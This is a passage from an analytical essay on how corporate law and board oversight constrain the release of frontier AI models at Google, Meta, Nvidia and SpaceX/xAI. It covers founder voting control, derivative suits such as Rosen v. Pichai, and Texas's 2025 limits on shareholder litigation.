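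The function also has wide discretion. When assessing the risk of misuse, it may consider that a competitor's model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards. At Anthropic, a decision that relies heavily on this argument needs the approval of the board and the trust. Google's framework gives its directors no such role. For a low-risk deployment, such as access for a few trusted testers, the function may let Google skip the full assessment of dangerous abilities.

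The approval rule covers public releases and some internal use. If a model might escape human control or greatly speed up AI research, Google needs the function's approval before high-risk internal deployments. If the risk is misuse by criminals, the rule applies only when people outside the company get access.

The GovAI writer notes that Google, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, does not appear to have written a separate framework to comply with California's SB 53. If it has not, SB 53 obliges Google to follow this one, and releasing a model above a threshold without the function's approval would break state law. But Google has never published who must approve a release, so a regulator would struggle to prove that the wrong people had approved one.

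### What Alphabet's board oversees

Alphabet's board set up a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025. Under its charter (Alphabet, *Risk and Compliance Committee*), the committee helps the board oversee the company's main legal, policy, reputational and operational risks, and must meet at least four times a year. It can investigate any matter with full access to Alphabet's records and employees, and can hire its own advisers. Managers responsible for risk may contact it directly at any time, so a head of safety would not have to go through the chief executive.

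The charter does not mention AI or give the committee power to approve or halt a product. It also excludes risks that the full board or another committee oversees directly, which could include AI risks, because the board has told shareholders that it oversees AI itself. According to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), the full board discusses AI strategy "regularly and extensively" at its meetings, and the committee deals with AI-related risks "as needed". A director on the committee could reasonably think that the full board was watching a particular risk, while the other directors thought the committee was.

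The board gave this description when it opposed a shareholder proposal from the United Church of Canada's pension plan, which wanted the audit committee's charter to cover the responsible development and deployment of AI. The plan complained that Alphabet had removed civil and human rights from its committees' written duties in October 2025. The board replied that broad categories let its committees adapt as risks change. That is a fair argument for a short charter, but a court looking for board-level monitoring would want minutes showing who discussed model safety and when.

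The same three independent directors make up both the audit committee and the new committee, which met once in 2025. A third committee, consisting of Page, Brin and the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can act on certain high-level business matters. It did not meet that year.

An earlier derivative suit over alleged antitrust violations is a more likely cause of Alphabet's new risk committee than the pension plan's proposal. Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Is Rethinking Board Risk Oversight* connects the committee with the suit's settlement. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the votes, credits the proposal, but this is hard to believe because the proposal criticizes what the board did when it created the committee. In the settlement, Alphabet had agreed to spend $500 million on compliance and oversight. The federal court in California pointed out in its *Order Requesting Supplemental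 Briefing* (2025) that this was a total rather than an addition to existing spending, and asked the parties for more information about the company's spending plans.

### Meta's review process and Zuckerberg's votes

Meta's earlier policy, the *Frontier AI Framework*, divided the process into planning, evaluating and reducing risks, and deciding. A central review was meant to involve "senior decision-makers" throughout. This makes management responsible for the review, but does not by itself give any senior person the power to refuse a release. In April 2026 Meta replaced the policy with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which it called "significantly updated and more rigorous" in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026).

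Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive, chairs its board and holds most of its shareholder votes. The board's audit and risk oversight committee has general responsibility for risk, but Meta is not known to have given it the power to halt releases, as OpenAI's safety committee can. If the directors blocked a release Zuckerberg wanted, he could vote them out.

Meta is not a public benefit corporation either, so its directors must ultimately connect any delay in a release to the interests of Meta and its shareholders. The investor James McRitchie sued Zuckerberg and other directors to broaden this duty, arguing that most shareholders own many companies, so directors should consider the harm Meta does to the wider economy. The Court of Chancery dismissed the claim in 2024, holding that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that one company. Under this ruling, Meta's directors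 may consider a catastrophe that would hurt everyone else, but shareholders cannot sue them for failing to consider its effect on the shareholders' other investments.

Founder control does not prevent derivative suits. Meta shareholders accused Zuckerberg and other directors of failing to make Facebook obey a 2012 privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission. The case went to trial in Delaware in July 2025 and settled on the second day for a reported $190 million. The claim depended on a binding order, and shareholders who objected to a lawful but reckless AI release would not have one to rely on.

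### What founder control changes

A founder with most of the votes has no right, as a shareholder, to order or forbid a release. Suppose Google's management plans to launch a model and six of Alphabet's ten directors vote to stop it. Pichai must obey, and Page and Brin cannot overrule the board by a shareholder vote. But Alphabet's shareholders can remove directors with or without cause, and the two founders together hold 52.7% of the votes. They could replace the six directors at a shareholders' meeting, or by written consent if the charter allows it, and the new board could allow the release. Neither founder could do this alone, so if they disagreed, the other shareholders would decide.

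Delaware law only slightly limits how controlling shareholders may use this power. In *Sears Hometown* (2024), a controlling shareholder had removed two directors and changed the bylaws to block a plan to liquidate the business. Vice Chancellor Laster held that a controller who intervenes like this must not harm the company intentionally or through gross negligence, and that this one had met the standard. The following year, Delaware's legislature protected controlling shareholders from damages for breaches of the duty of care. A founder who honestly believed that a delayed model was safe would therefore run little legal risk by removing the directors who had delayed it.

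The threat alone may keep directors from objecting, as Laster feared in the Moelis case. As at Anthropic, founder control can also protect a decision to hold back a profitable model.

The founders' control comes from shares that carry extra votes. Alphabet's Class B shares have ten votes each, its Class A shares have one and its Class C shares have none. Class B makes up 6.9% of all shares but has 58.9% of the votes. Shareholder proposals therefore fail at Alphabet if the founders oppose them, and all ten shareholder proposals failed in June 2026. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimates how the other shareholders voted by assuming that every Class B share sided with the board.

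| Proposal | Support, all votes | Estimated support without Class B |
|---|---|---|
| One vote for every share | 31.10% | 95.9% |
| Report on oversight of data used for AI | 12.21% | 37.6% |
| Report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.26% | 28.6% |
| AI oversight in the audit committee's charter | 3.73% | 11.5% |

The first result shows that the founders can defeat a change that nearly all other shareholders want. Their votes also guaranteed that the AI proposals would fail, but those proposals would have failed anyway. Even on these estimates, about nine in ten of the other votes on the AI oversight proposal were against it or abstentions. Some outside investors may have thought the board already oversaw AI adequately, or disliked the choice of committee.

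### The suit over Google's training data

Shareholders who cannot win a vote can still sue. On November 11, 2026, Phil Rosen filed a derivative suit, *Rosen v. Pichai*, against Alphabet's ten directors and three other executives in federal court in San Jose, California. *Alphabet investor sues Pichai and 12 others over Google's AI training data* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the complaint alleges breach of fiduciary duty, unjust enrichment and misleading proxy statements. Rosen wants damages for Alphabet, the return of executives' pay and better board oversight. Alphabet had not responded by November 29, and no court has tested the allegations.

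Rosen alleges that Google trained its models on pirated books, scraped images and copied music, and took voiceprints from hundreds of thousands of hours of recorded speech. An Illinois law on biometric privacy requires companies to notify people and get their written consent before collecting such data. Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Shareholder Sues Pichai, Page, Brin and Board Over AI Training* (2026) summarizes the warnings that the directors allegedly ignored:

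- Copyright suits against Google from July 2023 and April 2024, which a court later combined, and a suit by musicians from March 2026.
- Settlements of earlier biometric claims against Google, for $100 million in one case and $8.75 million in cases about schoolchildren.
- Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The complaint apparently attributes this to a case brought by music publishers, though Anthropic reached it with authors.

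The complaint calls these red flags "blazing red", according to Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*. They fit the Delaware cases better than most AI safety warnings would, because binding law covers copyright and biometric privacy. The copyright suits also involve harm much like the harm Rosen alleges. The $100 million settlement is less similar, because it concerned faces in Google Photos, not voices.

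But a lawsuit doesn't prove that the company broke the law, and directors may honestly believe that it will win. The law on AI training is also unsettled. In June 2025 a judge in the same federal district held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, which copyright law permits, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Rosen's allegations about pirated data are therefore more promising than a general objection to training on copyrighted work. Rosen would still have to show that the directors knew where the data came from, or deliberately avoided finding out.

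The claim about share buybacks looks weaker. Rosen argues that Alphabet overpaid when it spent $169.6 billion on its own shares between April 2023 and November 2025, because investors did not know about the legal risk. But the first of the copyright suits became public in July 2023. If those suits were obvious warnings to the board, investors could read them too, so Rosen needs evidence that the directors knew something worse than what was public.

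Before the case reaches trial, Rosen will probably have to show that at least five of the ten directors could not judge the claim impartially. Page, Brin and Pichai are the easiest to challenge, because the board does not classify them as independent. The complaint also singles out the three members of the audit committee for their "heightened responsibilities", but the court in the Citigroup shareholder litigation held that serving on a committee does not by itself show bad faith.

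Rosen has also sued Apple's leaders through the same law firm, Bottini & Bottini (*Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint*, 2026). That suit also claims that directors and executives knowingly built AI services on copyrighted material, according to Law360's *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement*. The similarity suggests that the suits rest on a legal theory the firm can use against many AI companies, and not necessarily on inside knowledge of Alphabet's boardroom.

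Neither suit concerns catastrophic risk. If Rosen won, Alphabet's board might have to monitor the company's training data more closely, but nobody would gain the power to stop a dangerous model. No court appears to have decided how the duty of oversight applies to such a model.

Alphabet also faces a proposed class action over what Pichai told the market about Gemini 3.5 Pro, which came late. An investor alleges that he made the model seem on track for a successful launch when its training results were "disappointing", according to Law360's *Alphabet Hit With Investor Suit Over Gemini Release Lag*. The investor does not object to the delay itself. A board that postpones a model for safety can therefore limit this risk by correcting earlier statements about its progress, although executives who have promised a date may be reluctant to do so.

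### The argument about Nvidia's board

Jensen Huang founded Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI models, but he holds only a small percentage of its votes. The danger is that Nvidia's directors will defer to a successful founder even though they have the votes to resist him. In *Nvidia board's idolatry of Jensen Huang could open the door*, a column written with Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, Tian (2026) argues that this deference exposes the directors to an oversight claim.

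The column is about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. In October 2025 the New York Times reported suspicions that Megaspeed was helping China evade American export controls. The following May a short seller, an investor who profits if the share price falls, alleged that Huang had "uncomfortably close ties" to Megaspeed's head. Tian and Sonnenfeld think the directors should have asked who carried out Nvidia's review and whether they reported to independent directors or to management.

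Export controls are binding law, and compliance with them is plausibly mission-critical for Nvidia, so the theory is sound in principle, but the evidence is much weaker. Nvidia said its review had found no sign of diverted chips, and it denies that anything about the relationship was unusual. The column consists mostly of questions about what the board knew, and it doesn't show that the directors knew of a violation or had no system for detecting one.

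Tian and Sonnenfeld also overstate the law when they write that a board cannot simply trust management even about unforeseeable risks. Directors may rely on management in good faith, and it is impossible to consciously ignore a danger that nobody could foresee. The directors would face a greater risk of liability if the minutes showed that they had learned of the allegations about Huang and then let his subordinates decide whether the allegations were true. Even a successful claim would concern who may buy chips, which is a different question from whether a developer should release a model.

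### SpaceX and the move to Texas

SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in February 2024. Musk announced the move two weeks after the Delaware Court of Chancery cancelled his pay package at Tesla. Before its merger with xAI, SpaceX reported to the Federal Communications Commission that he held nearly 80% of its votes. The merger changed the number of shares, so that figure is now only a rough guide.

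xAI started in Nevada as a benefit corporation, roughly the equivalent of a Delaware PBC, but had given up that status by May 2024, as CNBC later reported. Its August 2025 risk management framework assigned "risk owners" to dangers such as weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. These people were responsible for reducing the risks, which does not necessarily include the final decision on a release. SpaceX has also signed the White House accord, with its loosely worded promise of a compliance review by a board committee.

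The move to Texas matters most if shareholders sue after a disaster. In May 2025 the state wrote the business judgment rule into its statutes through Senate Bill 29. The rule applies to listed Texas companies and others that opt in. Courts must presume that directors and officers acted in good faith, on an informed basis, in the company's interests, and in obedience to the law and the company's governing documents. A plaintiff must overcome that presumption and prove a breach of duty involving fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's legal powers.

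This could be considerably harder to satisfy in an oversight claim than Delaware's test. A Texas judge would have to decide whether a complete failure to monitor safety, as alleged at Blue Bell, counts as "intentional misconduct". The statute also clearly protects officers, whose protection under Delaware's presumption is less settled. An executive who carelessly released a dangerous xAI model would probably be safer from a shareholder's claim in Texas than in Delaware.

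Many shareholders might not get as far as that argument. The same law lets a listed company set a minimum stake, of up to 3% of its outstanding shares, that a shareholder or group of shareholders must own to bring a derivative suit. An unlisted company can do the same if it has at least 500 shareholders and has opted in. At a company worth $1 trillion, a 3% minimum would require plaintiffs to own $30 billion in stock. If the founder owned 40% of the shares, they would need one in every twenty of the remaining shares. Delaware sets no such minimum for derivative suits at ordinary corporations, so Rosen could sue Alphabet's directors without disclosing how many shares he held.

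Texas also restricted the evidence that shareholders can collect before they sue. They cannot inspect emails, text messages or social media posts as company records unless those communications put a corporate action into effect. Shareholders would therefore normally be unable to inspect an engineer's message warning the chief executive about a model, though they might obtain it later if their suit went ahead.

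Supporters of the law argue that it protects directors from expensive suits by people with almost no stake in the company. The argument has some force, since a shareholder with a few hundred dollars invested can impose large legal costs on everyone else. But a 3% threshold also excludes most investors with serious complaints. These investors also cannot replace the directors of a founder-controlled company, so they may have no practical remedy except to sell their shares.

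The change in state of incorporation does not affect safety regulation or investors' own claims under federal securities law. California can enforce SB 53 against a developer wherever it is incorporated. If xAI's leaders knowingly broke the company's published safety framework in breach of that law, that would also be a "knowing violation of law", one of the few grounds on which shareholders can still win under Texas law.
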